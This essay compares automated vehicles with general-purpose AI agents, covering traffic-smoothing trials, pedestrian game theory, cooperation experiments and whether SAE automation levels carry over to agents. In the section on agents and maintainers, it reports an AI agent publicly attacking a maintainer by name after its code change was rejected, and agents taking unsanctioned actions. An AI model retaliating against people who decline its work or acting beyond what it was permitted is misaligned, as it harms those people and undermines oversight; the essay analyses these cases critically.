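People usually cannot choose whether to share a road with an automated vehicle, whereas a company can limit its coding agent to projects that have agreed to accept the agent's work. People sharing the road have no duty to supervise the vehicle or answer its requests, but its presence may still change how they drive, walk or work.

### How one car can calm the traffic behind it

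In dense traffic, a driver who brakes slightly can make the driver behind brake a little harder, and so on until somebody stops. This creates a stop-and-go wave, a patch of slow traffic that travels backwards along the road as cars pass through it. It can form without a crash, a junction or a lane change.

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), Stern, Cui and colleagues tested whether a single car could damp these waves. They did three runs on a circular track 260 metres around, two with 21 cars and one with 22. They told the drivers to behave as if in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would smooth out the waves on purpose. In one car, a computer could control the speed while a person steered. People drove all the cars at first, and a wave appeared within three minutes in every run.

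The controlled car damps the wave by driving at the average speed of the traffic. Suppose the car ahead alternates between 10 seconds at 10 metres per second and 10 seconds at 5. The controlled car drives at a steady 7.5 metres per second. The gap between them grows by 25 metres in the fast phase and shrinks by 25 metres in the slow phase. Both cars cover 150 metres in 20 seconds, but the controlled car never brakes, so the driver behind it has no reason to brake.

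It also needs a rule for when the gap becomes too small. In the most successful run, the car kept to its chosen speed above a gap of 6 metres, slowed below that, and stopped at 4.5 metres. These distances increased if it was catching up with the car ahead. At a closing speed of 3 metres per second, it began to slow at 15 metres and stopped at 7.5.

The table compares all the cars' driving during the first wave with the best period of control in the same run.

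| | Computer, with a speed chosen by an observer | Trained human driver | Computer that estimated the average speed itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in speed | −81% | −50% | −55% |
| Fuel use | −43% | −22% | −28% |
| Hard braking, per car per km | 8.58 to 0.12 | 9.50 to 2.27 | 9.66 to 2.47 |
| Cars passing per hour | +14% | +10% | −3% |

These results come from the best periods of one run of each method, so they show what is possible more than what to expect. The first method also depended on choosing the right speed. At 7.5 metres per second, the car matched the traffic almost exactly. When the observer raised the car's speed to 8 metres per second, it caught up with the car ahead and a wave formed again. A wave also returned when the researchers switched the controller off.

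The human driver damped the wave by aiming for a steady speed, without any automation. The benefit to the drivers behind therefore came from how the car moved, and classifying the car by its level of automation would not have predicted it. In terms of goals, the controlled car was assisting these drivers, because the researchers had designed it to make their driving easier. If an ordinary car happened to have the same effect, the benefit would be only incidental.

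### A hundred controlled cars on an open freeway

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a similar approach in real traffic. In November 2022, the researchers sent 100 cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. A central program sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile phone network, and software in each car adjusted its cruise control. The program's outside traffic data was about three minutes old, so it first had to estimate current traffic. Along a four-mile stretch, 276 cameras tracked every vehicle.

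The controlled cars did not remove the traffic waves, and the researchers had not expected so few cars to do so. The best evidence that they helped comes from a wave on 16 November. It shrank as two cars with active controllers passed through it, grew as four cars with inactive controllers passed through, and shrank again when several more cars with active controllers arrived. Fuel use that morning was also high in an area where a group of cars had inactive controllers.

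Lee and colleagues reasonably call the story of this wave an anecdote. Nobody randomly assigned the controllers to be on or off, and drivers might have switched them off because traffic was already bad. The fuel figures for the surrounding traffic are also estimates from a model of how cars use fuel at different speeds, whereas the ring-road researchers measured each car's consumption.

The trial also depended on its drivers switching on the controller. The researchers had trained them to do so whenever they were in their assigned lane, but the controller was active only 38% of the time on 16 November. This rose to 78% the next day, partly because drivers had become more comfortable with it and partly because the connection was more reliable. The people behind could therefore lose the benefit because of another driver's decision.

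*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports on one car in the same trial that ran a different controller. The variance in speed was 50% lower over the 1.4 km behind the car than in front of it. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and the waves began to return about 600 metres behind it. This comparison is more systematic than the account of a single wave, but it covers only one car, and traffic in front of a car may differ from traffic behind it for other reasons.

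Benjamin Seibold, one of the researchers, had predicted that the benefits would reach "all vehicles on the road, not just the automated vehicles", according to Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022). The measurements support this for vehicles close behind a controlled car, but they do not show that every automated car has this effect. Lee and colleagues note that carmakers design commercial cruise control mainly for the safety and comfort of its user. A manufacturer that wanted to help the drivers behind would have to make that a design goal.

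The controlled car works by leaving a gap, and on an open freeway, unlike on the ring road, another driver can move into it. That driver gains a place, and the controlled car has to drop back to create a new gap. Cutting in becomes more tempting the more reliably the car drops back.

### The pedestrian who knows the car will stop

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses the same temptation for people crossing the street. It treats a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both suffer if neither does. The invented numbers below illustrate such a game, with the pedestrian's payoff first in each cell and the car's second.

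| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 2, 0 | −1,000, −500 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |

Whether a pedestrian should cross depends on how likely the car is to stop. Crossing is better than waiting if they are sure that it will stop, but waiting is far better if they are sure that it will keep going.

Suppose the pedestrian thinks one human driver in 100 will fail to stop, perhaps because the driver is drunk or looking at a phone. The expected payoff from crossing is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −8, so the pedestrian waits. If they think a robotaxi will fail only once in 10,000 times, the expected payoff is about 1.9, so they cross. The pedestrian wants the same things in both cases and decides differently only because they expect the robotaxi to be more reliable.

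In Millard-Ball's analysis, the pedestrian gives way to a conventional car but not to a self-driving one. He explains in UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* that the pedestrian knows an automated car "will not be drunk or distracted" and will obey the law.

Manufacturers have good reasons to build cars that stop for pedestrians. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, points out that hitting a pedestrian would create enormous legal problems for the industry, and that Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles. A company that pays for every collision will want its cars to avoid them even when the pedestrian is at fault.

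Millard-Ball thinks cautious cars could encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking. But UC Santa Cruz reports that he also expects the cars to be slow in city traffic, which could discourage people from using them.

Not everyone who steps out in front of an automated car is exploiting it. Someone on a marked crossing may have the right of way, in which case a car that stops for them corrects an old problem by doing what a human driver should have done. "Competition" better describes a person who uses the car's caution to gain something while making its rider worse off, for example by walking slowly across a busy road away from any crossing.

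The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that pedestrians in this game can take advantage of automated cars only if they can recognise them. With the game's invented numbers, a pedestrian who could not tell the cars apart would start crossing in front of them only once about 81% were automated. Until then, the risk of meeting a careless human driver would protect the automated cars too. Robotaxis with large roof sensors are easy to recognise, so they lose this protection.

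Millard-Ball's result is a model prediction that he had not tested on a street. Real pedestrians may also wait out of politeness, or because they trust the car less than he assumed.

### Cooperation with machines in experiments

Economic games can test whether people would take advantage of a machine that cooperates. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of 600 people in Japan with those of 604 people in the United States, using US data from a study the team published in 2021. Each person played one game with either another person or an AI agent and earned points that the researchers converted into money, up to about $2.

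In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. In the other game, a Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players choose at the same time. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain more by betraying a partner who cooperates.

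| Share who cooperated | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| United States, second player in the Trust game | 75% | 34% |
| Japan, second player in the Trust game | 66% | 56% |
| United States, Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Japan, Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% |

The Trust game provides better evidence of exploitation than the Prisoner's Dilemma because the second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so fear of betrayal cannot explain a selfish choice. Americans were less than half as likely to return the AI agent's trust as a person's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player might refuse to cooperate because they expect the AI not to. But even among Americans who predicted that their partner would cooperate, 54% cooperated with an AI agent, compared with 71% with a person.

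Differences in guilt may be one explanation. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt afterwards at 0.7 on average, while Japanese participants rated theirs at 2.5. People in Japan reported similar feelings about exploiting machines and humans, but Americans felt bad only about exploiting humans.

When Karpus and colleagues combined the two games, Japanese participants who had reason to expect cooperation returned it 61% of the time with AI agents and 69% with people. This difference was too small to distinguish from chance, but that does not prove that people in Japan never exploit machines. The results better support the conclusion that the gap between how participants treated AI agents and people was smaller in Japan. A robotaxi company could therefore be wrong to assume that people in one country will treat its cars the way people in another do.

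Karpus et al. are interested in agents that work for somebody else, such as an automated vehicle that a cyclist meets in traffic. In their example, a broken-down truck narrows the road as two cars approach from opposite directions. If both slow down, they can pass each other. A driver who expects the other to slow down can push through and force the other to brake. If both try this, both have to stop. The invented robotaxi is in a similar position when it pulls out around the delivery van.

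However, a small bonus in an online game is very different from a possible collision. The AI partner also had no passenger, so participants may have felt that taking its points hurt nobody, whereas a driver who cuts off a robotaxi may delay a person. An experiment could test this with a visible rider in some trials and an empty car in others. If people cut off only the empty cars, the problem would be that they forget a machine may be acting for a person.

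### Attacks on robotaxis

Some people go beyond obstructing automated vehicles and attack them. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo robotaxi and set it on fire. In June 2025, people burned several Waymo cars in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids.

These attacks do not fit the model of the calculating pedestrian, because burning a car does not save a pedestrian any time. Some attackers may have opposed the company, while others may have been angry about something else or enjoyed the destruction. Only the first group clearly has a dispute with the company, so a classifier would need more information about the others before recording a confrontation.

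A robotaxi's caution makes it easy to trap, though it does not explain why people attack it. One person in front and another behind may be enough to stop it from moving. People surrounding a human driver may keep their distance because they cannot be sure what the driver will do. Lorente and colleagues explain that automated cars cannot fully understand complex human situations. A car that cannot tell a protest from a group of friends crossing the road should stop for both.

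Making the cars less predictable would be a terrible solution, because a company would have to let its cars hit people to deter pedestrians from crossing. In the hypothetical pedestrian game, crossing stops being worthwhile only if the car fails to stop for about one person in 500.

A penalty could have the same effect without endangering anyone. Crossing in front of the robotaxi is worth about 1.9 points to the pedestrian. If the authorities caught one in ten of the people who deliberately obstructed a car, a penalty equivalent to more than 19 points would remove the incentive. This would work only if the law separated deliberate obstruction from ordinary crossing, since otherwise it would punish people for relying on a safety feature. The penalty would also do little to deter an angry crowd that does not expect the police to catch anyone.

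### Conflicts between agents and maintainers

AI agents also affect people who did not choose them, but most of the evidence so far comes from individual incidents.

One of these closely resembles the invented case. In February 2026, an AI agent submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. A volunteer maintainer rejected it because the project had reserved that task for human contributors. The agent then published a blog post accusing him by name of gatekeeping.

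This was a confrontation, because a disagreement about one change became a public dispute. A person used his right to refuse the change, and the agent then targeted his reputation. The roles were the reverse of those around a robotaxi, where people can take advantage of a cautious machine.

The Matplotlib case also shows what the usual way of listing an agent's effects can miss. A company that followed its coding agent's task from start to finish might stop at the maintainer's decision to accept or reject the change. But if the agent can also publish text, the list has to include what it might do after a rejection. The maintainer can protect the library by rejecting the change, but doing so does not protect him from a blog post. In the invented case, the administrator could prevent such a post by allowing the agent to submit changes and answer comments but not to publish elsewhere.

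In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions that affected a real maintainer. Incidents like these show that confrontations happen, but not how common they are. Maintainers are more likely to write about an agent that attacks them than about one that accepts a rejection.

An agent that always gives way would also be easy to exploit, as with the robotaxi. Suppose the coding agent's developer designed it to satisfy every reasonable request from a maintainer. The maintainer checking its change to the date function could ask it to fix ten unrelated faults before she accepts the change, and the accounting company would pay for the computing time. She might see this as fair compensation for her hour of checking, and many people would agree. But another maintainer could make the same demand without ever intending to accept the change.

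The American results in the Trust game suggest that people might do this to an agent more readily than to a human volunteer. Whether they do so in open-source projects is unknown. A maintainer can deal with the same agent for months, while participants in those games played with their partner only once. An agent's operator could stop contributing to a project that abused the agent's work, which those players could not do.

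### What a traffic experiment for agents would measure

Researchers do not seem to have run a controlled experiment, comparable to the traffic trials, on how AI agents change the behaviour of people who share an online space with them. GitHub's figures show how many requests agents start and how many of those requests projects accept, but not whether maintainers treat other people differently as a result.

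An agent could plausibly have a similar damping effect. Maintainers have limited time, so if an agent sends 40 changes in one evening, human contributors may have to wait days for an answer. An agent that sent two a day and held back when the queue was long would leave maintainers more time for them. These contributors are like the drivers behind the controlled car, because the agent's pace affects theirs even though they never deal with it.

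Researchers could test this by randomly assigning projects that agree to take part to one of three groups. The first would receive an agent's changes as soon as they were ready, the second would receive the same changes at a steady pace, and the third would receive none. The researchers would compare how long human newcomers waited for a reply, how often maintainers rejected their contributions, and how many newcomers came back. Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of the Nashville trial, where a controller might have been off because the traffic was already bad.

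The group without an agent is important because comparing only the other two would not show whether newcomers are better off with the agent. If newcomers waited four days when changes arrived in bursts, two days when they arrived at a steady pace, and one day with no agent, pacing would reduce the harm, but newcomers would still wait longer than they would without the agent. Similarly, a controlled car may smooth a traffic wave and still add one more vehicle to a crowded road.

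### Competition for jobs

The junior programmer loses practice to the coding agent, but an invented case cannot establish how many people this happens to.

In the August 2026 update to Stanford's "Canaries" research on AI and employment, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This fits the idea that AI replaces the simpler work that companies used to give beginners.

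Remote work is a rival explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, are also jobs people can do from home. Beginners learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues and asking them questions, so a company whose staff work remotely may prefer to hire people who need less training. Young workers in these jobs could then fall behind even if nobody used AI.

Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing exposed jobs done at home with equally exposed jobs done on site. Remote work would be the more likely cause if young workers fell behind only in the jobs done at home, and AI would be more likely if they fell behind equally in both. The two could also reinforce each other, for example if a manager who finds it hard to train a junior remotely gives the work to an agent.

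Even if AI caused the whole gap, "competition" would not always be the right category. One company may stop hiring juniors because an agent is cheaper, while another may assign a few repairs to its agent without noticing that a junior used to learn from doing them. Both cases look the same in employment figures, but the agent is competing with juniors only in the first, and the second company might reverse its decision if someone pointed out the problem.

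The taxi driver can respond to the robotaxi by lowering his price or waiting outside a busy station. The junior programmer has less room to respond because the employer decides who gets the repair. For someone who has not yet been hired, there may be no particular agent or company to name, so a scheme based on person–system pairs would have no system to pair with that person.

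## Testing whether a vehicle category carries over to a general-purpose agent

A coding agent that paces its pull requests is a little like a car that smooths the traffic behind it, and a maintainer who takes advantage of an obliging agent is a little like a pedestrian who steps out in front of a robotaxi. These similarities are enough to suggest an experiment, but not to justify relying on a vehicle category to design or govern an agent. The category fits the vehicle for particular reasons, and some of them may not apply to the agent.

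### What makes an analogy reliable

In an argument from analogy, we reason that because two things are alike in some ways, a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found an acceptable rule for telling which arguments of this form are valid. Counting similarities does not work as such a rule. In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid listed ways other planets resemble Earth, such as orbiting the sun and having moons, and thought it reasonable to suppose that they might be inhabited too. John Stuart Mill later appears to have rejected the argument because people knew so little about other properties that might matter.

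In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse set out such comparisons in a table with two columns, one for the familiar thing and one for the new thing. Three terms that John Maynard Keynes had introduced in 1921 help to sort the rows:

- The positive analogy consists of the known similarities.
- The negative analogy consists of the known differences.
- The neutral analogy consists of features of the familiar thing that the new thing may or may not share.

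Hesse also considered how the features within each column depend on one another. She held that an analogy fails if a known difference affects a feature that is causally important to the comparison. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat with a flowing fluid. In her view, the analogy became unacceptable once physicists discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, does not keep its total quantity as it flows.

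Critics reply that a difference can matter for one purpose but not another. For example, a box has a dimension that a rectangle lacks, but the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter, and this correctly suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. Anyone comparing a car with an agent therefore has to decide first what the comparison is for.

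The psychologist Dedre Gentner reached a related view by studying how people understand analogies. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) distinguished analogy from literal similarity. A later summary, *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding between different things, whether or not the things are alike. Electricity in a wire looks nothing like water in a pipe, but a voltage difference drives the current much as a pressure difference drives the water. People prefer to carry over relations connected by a cause or a mathematical law, rather than separate resemblances.

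A 1-to-5 scale is a surface feature. The relation behind Level 3 is that a driver may stop watching the road because the car will alert them in time to take over. If a developer labels an agent Level 3 but the agent won't give that alert, a user who knows the vehicle levels may stop watching it when they shouldn't.

### A test in four steps

The test proposed below is based on Hesse's table and Gentner's emphasis on linked relations. Nobody has tried it on a large set of categories.

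1. Write down what people conclude from the category, such as "this person may look away".
2. List the conditions that make the conclusion true in driving, and note which of them depend on others.
3. Check each condition for one agent doing one kind of work, and record whether it is present, absent or unknown.
4. Keep the category if every condition is present. Amend it if someone can supply a missing condition, or can limit the category to work where the condition holds. Drop it if the conclusion depends on a missing condition that nobody can supply.

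A condition marked "unknown" belongs to the neutral analogy. For safety, a company should treat it as absent until someone has checked. In 1749, for example, Benjamin Franklin listed 12 features that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, reasoned that lightning might also be drawn to metal points, and called for an experiment to test this.

Courts already reason in much the same way. In 1932, the House of Lords found a manufacturer of ginger beer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The manufacturer could have foreseen the harm, and the customer had no chance to examine the drink. A court later applied the principle to a firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. Another court did not apply it to a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he could have examined the crane and knew about the defects. Although a lift looks more like a crane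 than like a bottle of ginger beer, the decisive condition was whether anyone had been able to check the product before it did harm.

### The fallback-ready user in full

The useful conclusion from calling someone in a Level 3 car a fallback-ready user is that they can read a book without making the journey unsafe. Three conditions support it:

- The car detects that it is reaching its limits.
- It warns the person early enough, and keeps driving while they put down the book and take in the traffic.
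- If they do not respond, it can reach a state that is safer than carrying on, such as standing still with its hazard lights on.

The SAE standard makes the last of these optional at Level 3, but without it a person who has fainted could be as dangerous as an absent one. The other two conditions depend on the first, because a car that does not detect a problem will not warn the person about it or stop for it.

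#### An error the agent does not notice

Suppose the coding agent's repair makes the date library accept 29 February 1900, a date that did not exist. The library's tests do not cover 1900, so they all pass. The agent reports success and submits the pull request without asking the engineer to take over.

An agent can often detect that it is stuck, because a missing password, a refused connection or a failed test produces an error message, which the surrounding software passes to the model. A plausible mistake may produce no message. The first condition is therefore only partly met, because the engineer can expect a request when something blocks the agent, but not whenever the agent is wrong.

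Cars make undetected mistakes too, but their engineers can specify limits on speed, weather and roads, and program the car to request a takeover before it crosses them. It would be much harder to specify such limits for an agent told to "repair faults in open-source software". A person in a car may also feel a burst tyre without any alert, whereas an engineer in a meeting would have no physical sign that an agent's work had gone wrong.

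Koopman argues that an automated system should never get stuck inside its intended environment, so if it does get stuck, either something has forced it out of that environment or its design has a gap. This distinction is useful for diagnosing a stuck robotaxi, but if an agent's developer has never specified an intended environment, nobody can tell which of the two happened.

#### An action that is already irreversible

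The engineer can close a pull request, but by then the maintainer may have spent her evening on it. A warning is useful only if it arrives early enough for the person to notice it, understand the situation and respond before the action happens.

If the engineer's meeting lasts another 50 minutes and the engineer then needs 10 minutes to understand the work, the agent has to give an hour's warning. Whether it does depends on how its developer designed it to ask.

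| Design | Warning before the pull request goes out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent waits for an answer | As long as the engineer needs | Enough time, at the cost of an hour's delay |
| The agent submits after 10 minutes unless someone objects | 10 minutes | 50 minutes too short |
| The agent submits first and asks afterwards | None | Too late |

An agent repairing a library can usually wait for its user, whereas a car on a freeway cannot stop the traffic while its user wakes up. The second condition can therefore hold for an agent, provided it recognises irreversible actions and pauses before taking them.

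Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, ask what an agent's equivalent of a car's takeover alert should be, and suggest that handoff points might be prompts or override features. The table also requires a prompt to appear before the action to count as the kind of alert a Level 3 user relies on. A prompt that appears afterward can still help with repairs.

#### A half-finished change

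The agent has to edit three files. It finishes two, then asks a question it cannot answer itself and gets no reply. If it is working on a separate copy of the library, it can stop, because nobody uses the unfinished version.

Stopping is much less safe if the agent is converting the dates in the company's live accounts. Half the records may be in the new format and half in the old, so an invoice due in March could appear overdue. Continuing might make things worse, but stopping leaves a fault in a system that people are using, much like stopping a car in a freeway lane. The solution is to prepare for an interruption, for example by converting a copy of the accounts and replacing the original only when every record is ready.

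Some tasks have no such solution. If an agent has emailed a correction to half of a company's customers, it cannot unsend those emails, and the other half still have the wrong information. Whether the third condition is met therefore depends on the task as well as the agent.

#### The result

The category needs amending. An engineer can reasonably count as fallback-ready for a coding agent on these conditions:

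- The agent works on a copy and can discard unfinished changes.
- It pauses before any action that it cannot undo, and waits for an answer without a time limit.
- Its request explains what it has done, what remains and why it stopped.
- Someone reviews the finished work, before it goes out, for errors that the agent did not detect.

The review makes up for the weakness in the first condition and also changes what the category allows. The engineer may go to the meeting, but the agent may not submit the pull request until somebody has read it.

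### Differences in the work and its surroundings

The SAE levels work because steering, controlling speed and watching the road are the same jobs on every trip. A general-purpose agent's work has no such fixed list of parts, and the agent may need help with all of one task and none of another, which weakens the case for giving the whole agent one level. A company can still use the category by assigning a level to each kind of task and listing that task's parts. Soder and colleagues ask whether researchers can find parameters for agents that correspond to steering, accelerating and braking. For the coding agent, a first list might be choosing which fault to fix, editing files, running code and contacting outsiders.

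Level 5 carries over to open-ended work even less well. The standard defines it by the roads and conditions that a typically skilled person could manage. That benchmark is reasonable for driving because most drivers can do roughly the same things, but no typical person is skilled at all of accounting, surgery and software repair. An agent's developer could choose a different expert as the benchmark for each task, but would then be making many separate claims.

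The operating domain is also harder to specify for an agent. Although roads change, a carmaker can still describe the speeds and weather a car is meant for. An agent's tools and websites may change overnight without its developer's knowledge. For example, a form might gain a new "confirm" button that places an order instead of showing a price. Soder and colleagues note that earlier agents worked through approved interfaces and websites, while newer ones can operate in an open environment. A company can recreate something like an operating domain by returning to a list of permitted tools, sites and actions. However, the content of a permitted site can still change, so the company should test the agent again whenever something on the list changes.

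The time available to respond also differs. A Level 3 driver may have seconds, and a long delay can be fatal. An agent can often wait for hours, which gives the user time to investigate but also time to forget why they started the task. Between requests, it may complete more actions than anyone can follow. The supervisor category therefore carries over poorly, since a supervisor can intervene in time only if the agent works more slowly or its important actions take effect after a delay. Unattended work also rules out the horse-and-rider relation.

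Soder and colleagues acknowledge that vehicles also differ from agents in posing an obvious and direct risk to life. Harm from an agent may instead be a violated right or a lost job opportunity. A vehicle's minimal risk condition is clearly meant to avoid a crash. For an agent, the safest state for one person's money may be the worst for another person's privacy, so a designer has to specify which harm to avoid before deciding what counts as a safe stop.

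### Differences in the people and the rules

An agent may run as hundreds of copies that nobody sees together. Each copy of the coding agent might send one polite pull request to a different library, and no maintainer would realise that 300 others had received the same faulty repair. A fleet of robotaxis can also share a fault, but each car occupies one place on the road, where the people around it can see it.

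"Bystander" carries over least well, because it assumes that the person shares the system's space. Someone affected by an agent may be in another country and never learn that an agent was involved. Soder and colleagues call this problem "invisibility" and recommend labels that show when an agent is responsible for a task. "Third party" is a better category for agents, because it requires only that the agent affects a person who did not choose it.

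Running many copies of an agent also affects whether one person can perform the human role. A Level 3 car has its own fallback-ready user, but a company might make one engineer responsible for 20 agents. If each agent asks for help every two hours and each request takes 10 minutes, the engineer would receive 10 requests an hour and need 100 minutes to answer them. Even if every agent met the amended conditions, one person could not perform the role for all 20.

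A car normally has one driver's seat, so it is usually obvious who is driving. An agent may have no equivalent. The engineer sets the task, the administrator restricts it, the maintainer asks for changes and a testing agent sends back results that influence the next step. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that external direction may come from a group of people or from another AI system. Gentner describes a sound mapping as one that matches each thing in one case to a single thing in the other. "Driver" fails that requirement because the driver's duties belong to several parties at once. It is better to name who decides each matter and whose instruction prevails in a conflict. For example, the maintainer may decide what enters her library, but a comment from her should not give the agent access to the company's accounts.

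Drivers also share a licence system and a road code. Lorente and colleagues describe road interactions as following explicit rules, such as those for turn signals, and implicit ones, such as body language. A person who sees a car indicate has a good idea of what it will do next. Agents and maintainers have fewer shared conventions. The maintainers of one project may welcome a second attempt after a rejection, while those of another treat it as harassment. The categories of cooperation and competition still make sense, but whoever applies them cannot assume that either side understood what the other was doing.

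The category "passenger" suits an agent's user only when a named person or body has checked the agent. A passenger can sit back partly because other people have checked the vehicle. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorisation before an automated vehicle can go on the road. Soder and colleagues point out that there was no comparable system for agents when they wrote in April 2025, so users had to take more care in choosing one. Someone who picks an unfamiliar agent from a website and lets it run may be as inactive as a passenger, but has no assurance that anyone has checked it.

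The last difference is that an agent, unlike a car, can argue for its own proposal in writing. A robotaxi's request for help can include a camera image of the traffic light. An agent's request may be a paragraph defending its proposal, and the person deciding may see little else. Analysts who worked with Claude Code mostly adopted whichever option it favoured, so wording a request neutrally is unlikely to be enough. This weakens the category of decider, because the person's judgement may not be independent. A company can address this by showing the person evidence other than the agent's own account, such as the changed lines of code and the original test results, before the agent's recommendation.

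### Similarities that hold up

Partial delegation, the main relation behind the vehicle categories, does carry over to general-purpose agents. A driver who stops steering may become worse at monitoring the road. Similarly, an engineer who leaves the repair to an agent no longer learns how the date function works, so may be worse at judging whether the repair is right. This similarity justifies recording how the person and the agent divide the work, even where a single level is too crude to describe it.

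Handover also applies to both vehicles and agents. The person taking over needs to know what the system has done and what it was about to do, and the handover is complete only when the person can do the work. Soder and colleagues suggest recording handovers and agents' decisions, which would let a company measure handover on both the agent's side and the person's.

Developers and users also know different things about the system's limits. A carmaker knows which conditions it tested, while the driver may know only that the car has behaved well for a year. An agent's developer may have records of failed tests that the user never sees, while the user may know that a particular library has an unusual rule about dates. With either system, a long run of good results can mislead people because it is weak evidence about rare conditions. The maker of a vehicle should therefore explain its limits to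 the user, and the same applies to agents. An agent's user also needs a way to tell the agent about limits that only the user knows.

Effects on people who do not use the system also carry over from vehicles to agents. A robotaxi takes up room on the road, and a coding agent takes up a maintainer's attention. Both relations can be classified by goals, because this requires only that one side's success affects the other's aims.

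Caution in robotaxis may invite people to exploit them, but whether caution in agents does the same is unknown. This part of the analogy is therefore neutral and needs to be tested on agents. Lorente and colleagues suggest that extending the comparison, starting with defensive driving, could help define design objectives for agents.

### Should people carry over levels or jobs?

Lorente and colleagues say that automated vehicles and agents can be "productively compared for multiple purposes". Soder and colleagues agree that the comparison is useful. They carry over both a set of numbers and the relation that a user's control falls as a system's autonomy rises, and they ask what should follow from that relation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who adapted the SAE scale to agents, also think that approaches from vehicle regulation need to take more account of what is new about agents.

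Koopman's roles may offer a way to carry over the jobs people do instead of the levels of automation. He designed the roles for physical equipment, however, so applying them to software extends them beyond their original use.

Carrying a job over to agents is easier than carrying over a level, because the test for each job does not involve a road. A responder, for example, could deal with a stuck car or a software library that no longer loads. Koopman notes that a pool of standby staff needs a way to sort requests and send each to a qualified person. This is at least as important for agents, since one agent may send requests about both tax and software on the same day.

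A level has the advantage of being a single number, which is easier to remember and compare than a list of jobs. A buyer can also use it to judge roughly how much help an agent will need before anyone has decided who will provide it. A company could therefore use a level to describe an agent at first, and a list of jobs to assign staff. If the two conflict, it should trust the list, because an agent described as independent still needs somebody to answer its requests.

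The popularity of levels among writers on agents is weak evidence that they transfer well. Gentner reports a 2015 study by Trench and Minervino in which people had to make a persuasive argument about a new situation. When the situation looked like one in a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, 70% drew on the film, compared with only 30% when the underlying relations were alike but the surface was different. Writers on agents may likewise have been drawn to numbered scales because agents resemble automated vehicles on the surface, though surface likeness often accompanies a useful deeper one.

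A familiar comparison can also guide research for too long. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and looked for a fork's vibration patterns in the light atoms emit. Quantum theory later explained that light differently. Similarly, if researchers look only for an agent's level on the scale, they may collect plenty of data on user involvement but little on invisible copies or persuasive requests, which the scale doesn't cover.

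### Agentic vehicles: the transfer in reverse

Some transport researchers now describe vehicles in terms borrowed from AI agents. In *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility* (2025), Yu, Frank and colleagues argue that new cars may have abilities that the SAE levels do not cover, such as interpreting a vague request, using outside services or explaining a detour. They call a vehicle with such abilities "agentic". They distinguish autonomy, which concerns what to do and how, from agency, which concerns why to do it and what else might be done.

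A passenger having a heart attack in a self-driving car illustrates the difference between autonomy and agency. A car with high autonomy and low agency might drive perfectly to the original destination, while one with high agency might detect the emergency, call for help and change course to a hospital. Both could have the same SAE level, because choosing a destination is not part of the driving task.

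Yu and colleagues therefore add a separate scale of agency. Eslami and Yu, two of the same researchers, use another scale in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) and also describe it as independent of the SAE levels.

| Level | Yu and colleagues | Eslami and Yu |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows fixed rules, as basic cruise control does | Follows fixed rules without memory or planning |
| 1 | Adapts to conditions, for example by avoiding traffic | Interprets the situation and makes recommendations |
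| 2 | Acts on a request such as "take me to a quiet place" | Carries out limited tasks with several steps |
| 3 | Discusses unclear goals and explains its plans | Adapts its objectives and weighs competing goals |
| 4 | Handles social and ethical questions and can form goals within limits | Negotiates and shares work with other agents |
| 5 | None | Sets its own goals and uses tools in many fields |

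A car that negotiates charging times with other agents but cannot hold a conversation would fit Level 4 in the last column. Its place on the other scale is unclear because that scale combines conversation, ethical reasoning and tool use in one number. Yu and colleagues present their levels as an example, and the details need work. For instance, they describe Level 1 as limiting people to predefined inputs, but they include some use of natural language in their list of its abilities.

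It is more useful to plot autonomy and agency on separate axes. Yu and colleagues use nine combinations of the two to show how a driver's role changes. When the car has little autonomy but more agency, the person still drives but receives advice. When it has a lot of both, the person sets goals and constraints instead of controlling the car. Yu and colleagues call some people in this position "supervisors", but Koopman's supervisor has a very different job, which is to watch for danger.

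Neither axis measures quality. Yu and colleagues warn that a highly agentic car could misinterpret a scene and raise a false alarm or interfere with the police. They also describe different ways to develop these cars. A company can add agency to cars that people drive, in which case the first thing to test is the quality of the car's reasoning and explanations. It can also perfect the driving before adding conversation, in which case the safety of the controls is tested first.

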